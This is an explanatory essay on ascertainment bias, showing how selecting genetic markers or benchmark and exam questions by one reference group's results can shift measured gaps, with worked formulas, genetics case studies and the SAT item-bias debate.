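Cattle have a much deeper division. In *How do SNP ascertainment schemes and population demographics affect inferences about population history?*, McTavish and Hillis (2015) modeled a history in which Indian cattle separated from the ancestors of European and African cattle about 280,000 years ago, while European and African cattle separated only 15,000 years ago. They simulated three versions: one without interbreeding, one with a little interbreeding between the two old lineages, and one that also had two Indian migrants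 per generation entering the African population.

They drew three samples of 1,000 sites from each simulated set of 47,506. The first sample was random. The second had 800 sites that varied in Europe and 200 chosen at random. The third had 800 sites that varied in at least two of the three groups, preferring those that varied in all three, and 200 chosen at random. The table gives the resulting FST values.

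| Interbreeding | Pair | Random draw | Varies in Europe | Varies in several groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Europe–India | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| None | Africa–India | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| A little | Europe–India | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| A little | Africa–India | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| More, from India into Africa | Europe–India | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| More, from India into Africa | Africa–India | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.32 |

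Choosing sites that vary in Europe lowered FST between Europe and India in all three histories. It lowered FST between Africa and India in the history without interbreeding but raised it in the other two. This way of choosing sites can therefore bias FST upward or downward, even for the same pair of populations.

Two opposing effects probably explain this. The European rule excludes sites where all Indian cattle have one allele and all other cattle have the other, which makes the groups look more alike. It also excludes sites that vary only among Indian cattle, which makes Indian cattle look more uniform and so raises FST. Interbreeding weakens the first effect because it leaves fewer sites where the groups differ completely. Sites that varied between groups but not within any of them made up 41% of the total without interbreeding, 31% with a little and 23% with more.

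Preferring SNPs that varied in several groups lowered every value in the table. It also hid the difference between the three histories, since FST between Europe and India was 0.55 to 0.57 in all of them. A researcher with only those SNPs could not have used this figure to tell whether the two lineages had interbred. The real cattle array that McTavish and Hillis examined favours sites that vary in European breeds and sites that both lineages share. They advise against using FST from SNP data to reconstruct how populations are related.

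The errors are often smaller for human populations. *Human ancestry correlates with language* compares FST from 19,075 chosen SNPs with FST from whole genomes, for pairs drawn from 26 population samples. The median difference was 0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.0002 to 0.0177. The researchers concluded that their choice of SNPs had not significantly biased FST.

The source of the panel can also make the bias nearly equal for the two populations being compared. When Price and colleagues chose SNPs in either Europeans or Chinese, FST between those two groups depended on how common the chosen alleles were. This dependence disappeared when they chose SNPs in the Yoruba of Nigeria, who are about equally distant from both.

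### Ancestry maps and where they shift

Many studies use SNPs to find out who is related to whom, and a biased choice of markers tends to distort these results less than it distorts estimates of diversity. The usual method, principal components analysis, condenses hundreds of thousands of SNPs into a few numbers per individual. The first number gives the individual's position along the axis on which the individuals differ most. Plotting the first two numbers gives a kind of map on which related individuals lie close together.

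López Herráez and colleagues got different heterozygosities from the two arrays but virtually identical maps. In both maps, the first axis separated sub-Saharan Africans from everyone else and the second ran from west to east across Eurasia. The same patterns appeared in both, and their order differed only after the fifth axis.

*A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis* offers a mathematical reason. An individual's expected position on the map depends on how far back, on average, its shared ancestors with each of the others lived. Finding SNPs in a small panel mostly enlarges the map by a common factor without changing its shape. The paper makes an exception for very strongly biased discovery, such as a panel of two copies from one of several very different populations.

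Dokan and colleagues produced a clear distortion with a much larger panel. They simulated three equally distinct populations, which formed three separate clusters on a map based on all the variable sites. When they used only SNPs from a panel of 100 samples from the first population, that population spread widely across the map and the other two merged into one dense cluster, because the SNPs that distinguished them from each other were no longer in the data. A merged panel from all three populations gave a map close to the original.

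*Nuclear and mitochondrial genetic structure in the Eurasian beaver (Castor fiber)* compares maps based on 104 random SNPs with maps based on 81 SNPs chosen because they varied in Norway. The second set greatly exaggerated the variation among Norwegian beavers relative to other Eurasian beavers.

A shift along one axis can also make animals appear to have ancestry they don't have. Researchers often estimate an animal's mixed ancestry from its position between two source populations. An animal 30% of the way from the first to the second is estimated to have 30% of its ancestry from the second. In McTavish and Hillis's history without interbreeding, African cattle had no Indian ancestry. A random draw of SNPs correctly gave an estimate of zero, but SNPs that varied in Europe gave 23%. With interbreeding from India into Africa, SNPs that varied in Europe gave 41%, compared with 31–32% under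 the other two rules. The estimates changed because they depend on position along an axis, and the axes rotated even though the groups kept roughly the same positions relative to one another.

More detailed models of ancestry also work well for some populations and badly for others. In *Modeling of African population history using f-statistics*, Flegontov, Işıldak and colleagues (2023) tested family trees of populations that allow for episodes of mixing. For each set of five populations, they fitted all 32,745 possible trees with two such episodes. For the 5,000 best trees, they then compared the fit to data from all sites with the fit to data from a standard list of about 1.2 million SNPs. About 70% of published genome-wide data on ancient humans comes from that list. The two measures of fit correlated at 0.95–0.99 for populations outside Africa, but at only 0.31–0.35 for a set of four African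 groups and one archaic human, such as a Neanderthal. A tree that fits the chosen SNPs well may therefore fit the full genomes badly, and the true history may look wrong.

Simpler estimates, such as ancestry proportions, can be consistent across different sets of SNPs, even in Africa. *9,000 years of genetic continuity in southernmost Africa demonstrated at Oakhurst rockshelter* compares its ancestry proportions, from standard SNP lists, with earlier estimates from SNPs that differ between Neanderthals and Denisovans, two archaic human groups. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.983, so they rank and space the individuals or groups in almost the same way. The correlation would not reveal an error that raised all the estimates equally.

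## When choosing questions changes the gap between groups

Genetic markers discovered in Europeans made Europeans look more diverse than Africans. A benchmark could similarly distort a comparison between languages or groups of people, but only if it resembles a genotyping array in the relevant respects.

### The argument in four premises

The argument by analogy has four premises:

1. Items enter the benchmark because of how a reference panel answered them, or because the panel supplied them.
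2. The property that admits an item also affects its score.
3. That property carries over only partly to other groups.
4. Nothing later in the design cancels the difference.

If all four are true, the gap on the benchmark differs from the gap across the whole candidate pool.

In genetics, the first two premises are true almost by definition, because researchers pick sites that vary and then measure how much they vary. The same is true of a benchmark whose builders filter questions by how often existing models answer them correctly, because the benchmark measures that same pass rate. But when builders keep only questions without copyright restrictions, their selection may be unrelated to difficulty.

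The link is weaker when the panel writes the questions. *Silencer* (2025), a paper on benchmarks written by language models, divides a model's advantage on its own questions into three parts. The wording may suit the model, the questions may cover subjects it is good at, and the answer key may contain mistakes that the model repeats when it takes the test. All three had an effect, but the answer key had the largest. A faulty key is a scoring error that would remain whichever questions the builder kept, so a model's total advantage on its own benchmark overstates how much the choice of questions contributes.

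Partial carry-over is easy to see in genetic simulations. When Dokan and colleagues chose SNPs in one of two populations, very rare and nearly universal alleles became scarcer in that population's data, while the pattern of allele frequencies in the other population hardly changed. *Genome-wide SNP profiling of worldwide goat populations reveals strong partitioning of diversity* reports that livestock studies usually underestimate a breed's diversity more when the breed is less closely related to the panel.

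A good design can make the last premise false. The goat researchers used an array based on a varied panel of breeds, and heterozygosity differed only moderately between continents. They concluded that any bias had little effect on their main results, but could not rule out some effect on the low figures for certain regions and for the wild bezoar. Benchmark builders could likewise use each group's answers to choose some of the questions, or reweight the chosen questions to correct for how they were selected.

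### How far the gap moves

Let a be an item's pass rate in group A, the reference group, and b its pass rate in group B. Across the candidate pool, these have averages μA and μB and standard deviations σA and σB, and their correlation is ρ. If the relation between them is a straight line, each item satisfies

b = μB + β(a − μA) + e

Here β = ρσB/σA is the slope of the line, and e is the part of b that a does not predict. With a slope of 0.6, a question that is 10 points easier than average for A is, on average, 6 points easier than average for B.

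A filter that looks only at a changes A's average by S, the selection shift. The leftover part e still averages zero among the chosen items, so B's average changes by βS. The new gap is

(μA + S) − (μB + βS) = (μA − μB) + S(1−β)

so the filter changes the gap by S(1−β).

Karl Pearson solved the general mathematical problem in 1902, and Aitken's *Note on Selection from a Multivariate Normal Population* gave a compact derivation in 1934. If selection moves the average of one variable by h standard deviations, it moves the average of a second variable by ρh standard deviations, where ρ is the correlation between them. Researchers studying university admissions still use related formulas because they have results only for admitted students. *Predictive validity of admission tests and educational attainment on preclinical academic performance* applies one to medical students selected on school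 grades and test scores.

Suppose the pool's average pass rate is 0.70 in A and 0.60 in B, the spreads are equal, and the correlation is 0.6, so the slope is also 0.6. The table shows how three filters change the gap of 0.10.

| Filter | Average in A | Average in B | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| Drop questions that are easy for A (S = −0.30) | 0.40 | 0.42 | −0.02 |
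| Drop questions that are hard for A (S = +0.15) | 0.85 | 0.69 | +0.16 |
| Drop questions that are easy for B, lowering B by 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.30 | +0.22 |

Dropping the questions that are easy for A reverses the gap, and dropping the ones that are hard for A widens it. Any filter that lowers A's average by more than 0.25 would put B ahead. Such a filter would be severe. If A's pass rates had a standard deviation of 0.25, it would keep very roughly the hardest third of the questions. The last row uses the same pool and the same strength of filter as the second, but selects questions using B's results instead of A's, and A's lead more than doubles.

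Here, filtering for difficulty puts the reference group, A, at a disadvantage, even though people often assume that a test built around one group favours that group. A question can be easy for A for reasons that also help B, such as simple arithmetic, or for reasons that help only A, such as a phrase common in A's language. Dropping the questions A finds easy removes both kinds of advantage from A but only the shared kind from B.

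The gap stays the same if S is zero or β is 1. S is zero, for example, when the builder chooses at random or drops easy and hard questions in amounts that balance. When β is 1, B's average moves exactly as far as A's. This happens if every question is harder for B by the same amount. β can also be 1 when the correlation is imperfect, if B's pass rates vary more than A's. With a correlation of 0.6, B's standard deviation would have to be about 1.67 times A's.

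If B's pass rates vary even more, β exceeds 1 and the filter has the opposite effect. Suppose a model answers nearly all questions well in English, with a standard deviation of 0.10, but its pass rates in Bengali vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.25. At the same correlation, β is 1.5. Removing easy English questions would lower the Bengali score more than the English one, widening the gap. So knowing that the builders filtered for difficulty in English isn't enough to tell which language's score fell more.

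### Measured carry-over between languages

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* gives a rough idea of ρ for translated tests. The researchers estimated each question's difficulty separately in each language, using the answers of just over 100 models. The rank correlation of these difficulties between pairs of languages averaged 0.50 for the mathematics problems in MGSM and 0.52 for the exam questions in Global-MMLU. On MGSM, the correlation was 0.67 for English and Spanish but 0.19 for French and Telugu. On Global-MMLU, the correlation was higher for science and medicine (0.59) than for other subjects (0.49).

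If spreads were equal and these correlations held for pass rates, about half of a typical selection shift would become a change in the gap. For a pair like French and Telugu, about four fifths would. But the correlations are of ranks, not pass rates, and β also depends on the spreads. The models all had fewer than 20 billion parameters, which makes them much smaller than today's leading systems, and different questions may be hard for those systems.

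*Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) measured the slope directly, though for stereotypes instead of accuracy. It tested ten open models on 362 English items, most of them from two existing benchmarks, and on machine translations of those items into seven languages. Each item has two continuations, one of which fits a stereotype. The score is 0.5 if the model assigns both the same probability and rises towards 1 as it assigns more to the stereotyped one. The average score was 0.536 in English, and every model scored lower in each of the other languages.

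The choice of items could explain why the models appear less biased in Hindi than in English, a gap that an auditor could easily mistake for a real difference. Suppose that unselected items would average 0.5 in every language, and that choosing stereotypes familiar to English speakers raised the English average by 0.036. With S = 0.036, the formula predicts how far the average in each other language should fall below the English average.

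| Language | Slope β | Predicted drop, 0.036 × (1−β) | Observed drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.37 | 0.023 | 0.007 |
| French | 0.38 | 0.022 | 0.017 |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 0.023 | 0.019 |
| Arabic | 0.18 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| Korean | 0.14 | 0.031 | 0.026 |
| Swahili | 0.26 | 0.027 | 0.029 |
| Hindi | 0.15 | 0.031 | 0.030 |

The prediction is close for Hindi and Swahili, somewhat too large for most of the others and three times too large for Spanish. It assumes that items that don't lean either way in English also don't lean, on average, in translation. In Spanish, these items still leaned slightly towards the stereotype, at about 0.515. The slopes and the drops come from the same data, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the prediction had been made in advance. Kumar also cannot tell whether the models have different associations in each language or whether translation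 changes an item's meaning.

Some of the carry-over is lost even when the language stays the same. When Kumar reworded the English items, mostly by translating them into another language and back, the slope was 0.66. Two English versions of the same test would therefore show a gap if someone had selected the items by their scores in one version.

### When the formula fails

In *A further note on multivariate selection* (1936), Aitken argued that the rule for averages holds whatever the shape of the population's distribution. But it requires a straight-line relationship between the pass rates in A and B. For example, it fails for three questions with pass rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in A and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 in B. The best-fitting slope is 1, so the formula predicts that no filter on A's pass rates will change the gap. Yet if we drop the easiest question, A's average falls by 0.15 and B's by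 0.20, so the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.15.

*The Truth about Linear Regression* explains that the slope of the best-fitting line depends on the distribution of the predictor unless the true relation is linear. If the relation is curved, a slope fitted to the full pool of questions may be wrong for the questions that a filter keeps. Relations involving pass rates are especially likely to curve near the limits of those rates. A pass rate can't exceed 1, and on a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing keeps most pass rates near or above 0.25.

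A single slope can also hide differences between kinds of questions. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Discovery*, a textbook chapter on finding out what tests measure, benchmarks are rarely homogeneous, and two models with the same average may be good at different things. Suppose that half of a benchmark's questions test arithmetic and half test idioms, and that differences in difficulty for A carry over fully to B on the arithmetic questions but not at all on the idiom questions. Dropping easy arithmetic questions until A's overall average falls by 0.20 leaves the gap unchanged, while getting the same fall by dropping easy idiom questions reduces A's lead by 0.20.

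The formula also assumes that the filter uses no information about B beyond what A's pass rates provide. If a bilingual reviewer rejects questions that read badly in Bengali, the remaining questions will be easier in Bengali than the formula predicts.

Random variation in the answers used for filtering does less harm if it is unrelated to B, but it makes S easy to overstate. Suppose model A has a pass rate of 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.5 on the rest, for an average of 0.70. A builder asks A each question once and deletes those it gets right. A's score on the remaining questions is zero using the same answers, but would be about 0.57 if the builder asked them again, because one sixth of them are easy questions that A happened to get wrong. The true shift is therefore −0.13, and the change in B's average depends on that figure. Comparing B's score with A's zero would show a very large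 gap in B's favour, mostly because the same answers were used both to filter the questions and to score A.

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs used to test image recognition. In 2019, researchers built a second test set, ImageNet-v2, to check whether models had become too closely fitted to the first. They matched the two sets on how often human annotators accepted an image's label, yet models scored 11–14 points lower on the new one. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that the matching caused much of the drop.

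They compare it to flipping coins. Pile A contains rigged coins that always land heads, and pile B contains fair ones. If you flip each coin ten times and keep the fair coins that land heads every time, the kept coins look the same as the rigged ones until you flip them again. The candidate images for ImageNet-v2 probably had lower acceptance rates to begin with, so those that matched the original images were more often ones whose measured rates were high by chance.

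Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new annotators. In the original data, ImageNet-v2 had a slightly higher acceptance rate than ImageNet (73% versus 71%). In the new data, its rate was clearly lower (80.7% versus 85.2%). After they corrected for this, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

### Where tests differ from genomes

Choosing genetic markers that vary in one population raises the heterozygosity measured there, so it normally makes that population look more diverse, as in the earlier example of mirrored frequencies. Choosing test questions, however, can raise or lower a score, so a filter based on English may help or hurt English.

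The closest match to a variable DNA site is an item that some panel members pass and others fail. If a share p of the panel passes, the variance of the result is p(1−p), which is zero when all pass or all fail. The chance that two randomly drawn members get different results is 2p(1−p), the same formula as heterozygosity. In the simplest statistical model of test items, p(1−p) is also the item's "information", a measure of how much the answer reveals about a test-taker's ability.

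Builders who favour informative items are therefore doing much the same as a laboratory that looks for variable sites. *DualEval* (2026), which calibrates models and test items together, found that the most informative 10% of items could reproduce the full ranking of models with a correlation of at least 0.95. It suggests that builders can retire the least informative items without harming the ranking. It also notes that how informative an item is depends on which models take the test, just as a site may vary in one panel and not in another.

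Even this close match does not produce the same bias, because favouring informative items pushes the average pass rate towards the middle. If half the items in a pool have a pass rate of 0.9 and half have 0.5, picking items in proportion to p(1−p) lowers the average from 0.70 to 0.61. In a harder pool, with rates of 0.1 and 0.5, it raises the average from 0.30 to 0.39. In a pool symmetrical around 0.5, the average stays the same, and so does the gap if the linear formula holds.

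A bigger difficulty is that there is no complete list of possible questions. If builders start with 10,000 questions and keep 1,000, they can calculate S by testing a model on all 10,000. If they simply write 1,000 questions, S has no definite value. Jo and Wilson (2025) note in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* that the benchmark's curator implicitly constructs the space of questions. For any finished set of questions, one can define a space from which it would be a fair random sample. Anyone who calls such a benchmark biased must therefore first state what it should have sampled.

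Even when everyone agrees on the questions, the pool is uncertain because each question can be worded in many ways. Jo and Wilson tested seven small models on eight tasks and compared scores on the original wording with averages over many variants. They found a systematic difference in 38 of the 56 model-task combinations, of up to 15 points. The direction of the bias varied between models. On a rhyming task, the original wording lowered one model's score and raised the scores of two others. There is no complete list of wordings that would settle the correct score.

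A geneticist also has no reason to think a site belongs less in a measure of diversity because it varies in only one population. With test questions, someone has to judge whether those specific to one group belong. *M-GATE*, the multilingual test of grammar and translation, includes items that linguists wrote about features of particular languages. Its developers found that these items exposed failures that translated English items could not, because the hardest features are the ones English lacks.

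Questions about a language's own grammar interfere with comparing the same reasoning skill across languages, so shared questions are better for that purpose. But a test of how well a model serves Bengali speakers would be biased if it left out Bengali grammar, because a low score on those questions may be exactly what these users need to know. The two aims have different pools of candidate questions and may have different true gaps.

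### Other errors that look similar

Ascertainment bias changes which items count towards the score, but not each item's pass rate. If there is a pool of candidate items, using all of them would therefore remove the bias. Several other errors would remain, though they can be hard to tell apart.

Contamination means that test items, or their answers, were in a model's training data. Contamination raises the pass rate on those items and can widen a gap between languages if the English version of a test is online and the translations are not. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes contamination more likely.

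In *AssayBench* (2026), models predict the results of published laboratory experiments on cells, and they do better on experiments from highly cited papers. The developers consider this consistent with models having read about the findings during training. But highly cited papers may also study better understood genes, whose results would be easier to predict without having seen them. If so, a benchmark made up of famous experiments would produce high scores simply because of which experiments were selected. The developers plan to add new experiments every quarter, which should reduce the chance that models have already read about the results. This will not fully separate the two explanations, because new papers also have few citations.

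A bad translation can change what an item tests. Kumar had a language model judge all 2,497 translated items, and it rated 69% as fully preserving the contrast between the two continuations. Scores fell by 0.033 on the imperfect translations and by 0.018 on the faithful ones, so poor translation made the drop larger. But when Kumar counted each English item once and subtracted the effect of rewording, the drop was 0.018 on faithful translations and 0.020 on all of them. Carry-over was also about as weak on faithful translations as on all of them. Even a perfect translation can have a different score, because an item that expresses a familiar stereotype in English may not do so in Hindi. However, the judge was a language model, not a native speaker, and may have missed subtle changes of meaning.

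Unrepresentative test-takers are usually a separate problem from unrepresentative questions. A school exam with a fair selection of mathematics problems can still give a misleading comparison between regions if only the best pupils in one region sit it. In speech recognition, the two problems overlap because the system is being tested and each speaker's recording is a test item. *Language technology practitioners as language managers* (2022) uses the term "evaluation bias" for a mismatch between benchmark data and the people who will use a system. If speakers of a dialect are missing because collectors never recruited them, the problem is sampling, but if collectors recruited them and then dropped the recordings that a reference system or transcriber could not handle, it is ascertainment bias. The finished dataset may look the same either way, so distinguishing the two requires records of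 how it was made.

A gap can also reflect a real difference between groups. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), models answered 62% of English questions correctly but only 48% of questions in Indian languages. The models may well be weaker in those languages, but the two sets of questions came from different benchmarks, which may differ in subject, difficulty, answer format and translation method. The researchers therefore do not attribute the gap to language alone, and say that isolating the effect of language would require a matched, translated benchmark.

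A gap caused by faulty questions can look real if there is a plausible explanation for it. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) reports a test in which models had to pick out made-up statements. One model, GLM, was right about 64% of the time on 500 Turkish items and 96% of the time on an equivalent English test. The researchers first took this as a sign of weaker ability in Turkish. Two other models did better on the same items, and their ranking matched their known competence in Turkish. Reports on GLM's training data also seemed to fit. But when someone read the Turkish items, which another model had generated, all of them turned out to be defective: 81% began with a cut-off conversational phrase such as "Of course", 12.2% had a made-up statement identical to the true one, and 6.8% had other defects.

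## Human tests built on one group's answers

Exam makers chose questions based on a trial group's answers long before AI benchmarks existed. In the United States, critics have argued for decades that this practice widens the score gap between Black and White test-takers. Much of the dispute concerns the SAT, a college admission test owned by the College Board and long developed by the nonprofit Educational Testing Service (ETS).

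### How a tryout favours the majority

Test makers usually try out a new question before it counts towards anyone's score. For example, SAT papers contained unscored questions, and students could not tell which ones they were.

The main statistic from a tryout is the item–total correlation, which shows whether people who get a question right also tend to do well on the whole test. It is

r = (M₁ − M₀) × √(p(1−p)) ÷ s

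Here M₁ is the average total score of the people who got the question right, M₀ is the average for those who got it wrong, p is the pass rate and s is the standard deviation of total scores. Shapiro, Slutsky and Watt (1989), in *Minimizing Unnecessary Racial Differences in Occupational Testing*, give 0.3 as a rough minimum for a good question. A negative value may mean the question is ambiguous or the answer key is wrong.

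Suppose 900 of the 1,000 people in a tryout belong to group A and 100 to group B. Half of each group has a total score of 60 and half has 40. In group A, 80% of the high scorers and 40% of the low scorers get question X right, but in group B the figure is 60% for both. Question Y has the opposite pattern, separating high from low scorers only in B.

| | Correlation in A | Correlation in B | Correlation in everyone |
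|---|---|---|---|
| Question X | 0.41 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Question Y | 0 | 0.41 | 0.04 |

A test maker who looks only at the last column keeps X and drops Y. A test full of questions like X would measure skill in A but not in B. Calculating the correlation separately for each group would reveal the problem. The Florida Department of Financial Services' *Annual Exam Report 2025* (2025) gives these correlations by ethnicity for insurance exams, but only as averages for each version of a test.

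Choosing X over Y does not change the gap, because 60% of each group gets either question right. The correlation can affect the gap if the groups' average total scores differ. Pooling the groups then adds the following amount to the covariance between an item and the total score, which is the correlation before scaling:

w(1−w) × g × G

Here w is the minority's share of test-takers, g is the group gap on the item and G is the group gap in total scores. The more an item favours the higher-scoring group, the higher its correlation.

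Shapiro and colleagues imagine a test of 100 questions on which two groups do equally well on 80, while the other 20 are biased in favour of one group. Those 20 would tend to correlate most strongly with the total score, so test makers would prefer to reuse them, and each new version would be more biased than the last. The reasoning is sound, but the effect is weak when the minority is small. If the groups make up 90% and 10% of test takers and the pass rate is near 60%, a 20-point gap on a question raises its correlation by only about 0.04, even if the groups' total scores are one standard deviation apart. If the groups were the same size, the same gap would raise it by about 0.10.

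### Every question on two SATs

Jay Rosner, a lawyer who runs the charitable arm of a test-preparation company, looked for this effect in SAT results. He and a colleague began with New York State data on four SATs. He told Undark, for its article *Born of Eugenics, Can Standardized Testing Escape Its Past?*, that White students had done better than Black students on every question except one.

He then obtained the answers of 100,000 randomly chosen students for each of two national tests, from October 1998 and October 2000. *Quantifying Unfairness in Admission Tests* (Rosner, 2007) reports that a higher percentage of White than Black students answered correctly on all 276 questions. On about a fifth of the 1998 questions, the gap was around 20 percentage points.

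In The Nation's *On White Preferences*, Rosner argues that ETS's routine selection of questions reproduces the existing score gap, because ETS keeps questions that high scorers tend to get right and high scorers are more often White. He does not accuse ETS of intending this. His main example is a vocabulary question about an actor's bearing on stage. In the tryout, the percentage of correct answers was 8 points higher among Black students than among White students, and the question never counted towards a score. He found several other rejected questions that Black students had answered correctly more often than White students, including one in mathematics.

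A large average gap can produce such a uniform result, which Rosner thought was statistically impossible without selection. In *Unfair Treatment vs. Confirmation Bias?*, Dorans (2010) reports average pass rates of 62% for 227,931 White test-takers and 49% for 28,753 Black test-takers on the 78 verbal questions of a 1999 SAT, a gap of 13 points. His standard deviations and correlation imply that the gaps on individual questions had a standard deviation of only about 4 points. If the gaps followed a bell curve, about one question in a thousand would favour Black students.

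However, that narrow spread describes only questions that had already been chosen for the test. The actor question was about five standard deviations from the average, so the questions in the tryouts probably varied more than those in the finished test. Nobody outside the testing organisations knows how many such questions they rejected. The College Board refused Rosner's request for more data in 2007, calling his earlier study "badly flawed".

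The testing profession's main reply is that a gap on a question may reflect a real difference in the skill it measures. If one group has had worse mathematics teaching, a fair algebra question will show a gap. The College Board told Undark that inequities in American education appear in every measure of academic achievement, including the SAT. Rosner's count cannot show whether schooling, the selection of questions or both caused the gaps, because all 276 questions could favour White students in any of these cases.

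### Comparing people with the same score

Testers look for differential item functioning, or DIF, to separate a difference in skill from a problem with a question. A question has DIF if it is harder for one group than for another among test-takers of equal overall ability. According to Dorans, ETS has screened SAT questions for DIF since the late 1980s, using the Mantel–Haenszel test.

The tester sorts people by total score and, for each score level, makes a two-by-two table of how many people in each group got the item right or wrong. The invented example below has three levels, but a real test has many more.

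| Total score | Group | Right | Wrong | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| | B | 200 | 400 | 33% |
| Middle | A | 2,000 | 1,000 | 67% |
| | B | 125 | 125 | 50% |
| High | A | 3,200 | 800 | 80% |
| | B | 100 | 50 | 67% |

The odds of a right answer are the number right divided by the number wrong. At the low level, these are 1 in A and 0.5 in B, so the odds ratio is 2. It is also 2 at the other levels. Real data are less tidy, so the method combines the tables into one figure:

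Σ(ad/n) ÷ Σ(bc/n)

In each table, a and b are the numbers of people in group A who answered correctly and incorrectly, c and d are the same counts for group B, and n is the total number of people. The sums here are 269.3 and 134.7, so the odds ratio is again 2. A ratio of 1 would mean no DIF.

The last step is to check whether chance could explain the result. At the low level, group B has 600 of the 2,600 people. If group made no difference, B would have about 277 of the 1,200 right answers, but it has 200. Across all three levels, B has 425 right answers instead of an expected 560. Chance would produce a standard deviation of about 14, and the shortfall of 135 is nearly ten times that. ETS puts an item with DIF this large in class C, which SAT makers try to avoid. They prefer class A, with little or no DIF, and allow class B.

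A related method, standardisation, expresses DIF in percentage points. If B's members passed the item at the same rates as A's members with the same total scores, 58.7% of them would get it right. The actual figure is 42.5%, so the DIF is 16 points. The full gap between the groups is 26 points, and the other 10 arise because more of B's members have low total scores.

### Why a shared bias is invisible

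*Examining the Measurement Quality of Tests Containing Differentially Functioning Items* (Roznowski and Reith, 1999) describes the Mantel–Haenszel test as comparing groups at constant levels of the trait being measured. But testers can't observe the trait directly, so they usually match people on total score, which comes from the same questions they want to check.

This makes the method circular. In the simplest statistical model of a test, the logarithm of the odds of a right answer equals the person's ability minus the item's difficulty. If every item is harder for group B by the same amount, for a reason unrelated to skill, the answers will look exactly as they would if everyone in B had that much less ability. Matching on total score then pairs B's members with less skilled members of A, and no item shows DIF.

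When most but not all items are biased, the method can flag the wrong ones. Suppose that 80 of 100 items are harder for B by an amount d and the other 20 are fair. The method measures each item roughly against the average handicap, which is 0.8d, so the biased items appear to disadvantage B by only 0.2d, while the fair ones appear to favour B by 0.8d. A tester who removed the items with the most DIF would remove the fair ones. Shapiro and colleagues therefore conclude that removing unusual items makes a test's bias more uniform but does not show whether the test as a whole is biased.

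Dorans reports that 452 of the 468 verbal questions on six SATs from 1999 were in class A, 15 in class B and one in class C. On the class C question, Black test-takers did better than White test-takers with the same score. These figures show that the questions were consistent with one another, but not whether they all shared a bias.

DIF screening may also help explain Rosner's result. On the 1999 test that Dorans analysed in detail, the share of Black test-takers who answered a question correctly ranged from 9 points below to 6 points above the share predicted from White test-takers with the same scores. On the actor question, Black students were 8 points ahead even without matching by score, and matching would probably have increased their lead because their average scores were lower. DIF screening would therefore probably have rejected the question too.

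Detecting a bias common to all the questions requires evidence from outside the test, and researchers have mostly used college grades. If the SAT understated Black students' readiness for college, they should earn better grades than White students with the same scores. According to *Eliminating standardized tests in college admissions*, studies have typically found the opposite, with Black and Latino students earning lower grades than their scores predicted. This is evidence against a large shared bias, but some of the same disadvantages may affect both grades and test scores. College grades are also available only for admitted students. Shapiro and colleagues raise the same problem with job tests, since employers can measure performance only for the people they hired.

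### The dispute over easy and hard questions

DIF can also follow a pattern across questions, even when it is small on each one. Freedle (2003), in *Correcting the SAT's Ethnic and Social-Class Bias*, reported that on easy verbal questions, Black students tended to do worse than White students with the same total score, but on hard ones they tended to do better. He suggested that easy questions use everyday words whose meanings vary between communities, while hard questions use rarer words that students learn mainly at school. He proposed an additional score using only the harder half of the test, and calculated that this would reduce the average difference between Black and White students by a third.

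Dorans, who works at ETS, found that Freedle had mistakenly divided the number of right answers by the number of people who attempted each question instead of by the number who took the test. Suppose that 40% of each of two equally skilled groups get a late question right. Everyone in one group attempts it, but half of the other group run out of time. Counting only those who attempted it gives pass rates of 40% and 80%, which makes the slower group look twice as good. *Differential Item Functioning for Minority Examinees on the SAT* (1988) had already reported evidence of such differences in speed for Black and Hispanic students. Dorans found that the advantage on hard questions was much smaller when he counted everyone.

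He also objected to using a harder test to reduce the gap. If a high-jump bar is set at eight feet, nobody clears it and the differences between groups disappear, but we learn nothing about how high anyone can jump. On one SAT, Black test-takers' scores were less consistent on the harder half, which had a reliability of 0.83, compared with 0.89 for the easier half (1 is perfectly consistent).

Santelices and Wilson retested Freedle's claim in *Unfair Treatment?* in 2010, using SATs from 1994 and 1999 and only Californians whose best language was English. Their four samples again showed a negative correlation between pass rates and DIF, so Black students did relatively better on harder questions. Inside Higher Ed reported their conclusion that neither Freedle's method nor the age of his data invalidated his claim of unfairness. The College Board replied that the results were inconsistent and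 that a Californian sample might be too narrow.

The samples were also small, with only about 700 to 900 Black test-takers for each year. Test-takers in two of the samples answered the same 1999 questions in different section orders, yet the correlation was −0.41 in one sample and −0.14 in the other. Dorans repeated the analysis with the national data and obtained −0.18, but he measured difficulty by Black students' pass rates, while Santelices and Wilson had used all students' pass rates. With their measure, his data gave −0.29, close to the average of their two figures. For the 1994 test, he found almost no correlation (−0.02) using Black students' pass rates.

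The two sides disagree less about the pattern than about what it means. Dorans had never disputed that a correlation exists, and he gives a possible non-cultural reason for it: hard questions are less reliable for lower-scoring groups. DIF can also correlate with difficulty even when it is too small to matter. The effect on any one question was small, since DIF on the 1999 test had a standard deviation of only 3 points.

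### Choosing questions to shrink a gap

Some test makers have deliberately chosen questions to reduce a difference between groups. For the 1937 revision of the Stanford–Binet intelligence test, the psychologists Lewis Terman and Maud Merrill dropped the trial tasks with the largest differences between boys and girls because they thought those tasks were probably unfair. The differences on the remaining tasks largely cancelled out. Boys and girls therefore had similar average scores partly because of how the tasks were selected, so the scores were not independent evidence that the sexes were equally intelligent.

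The psychologists could not have made the same adjustment for race, because their trial group was entirely White. According to Undark, Terman had developed his original scale mainly on White, middle-class Americans and left out Black, Native American and Latino children.

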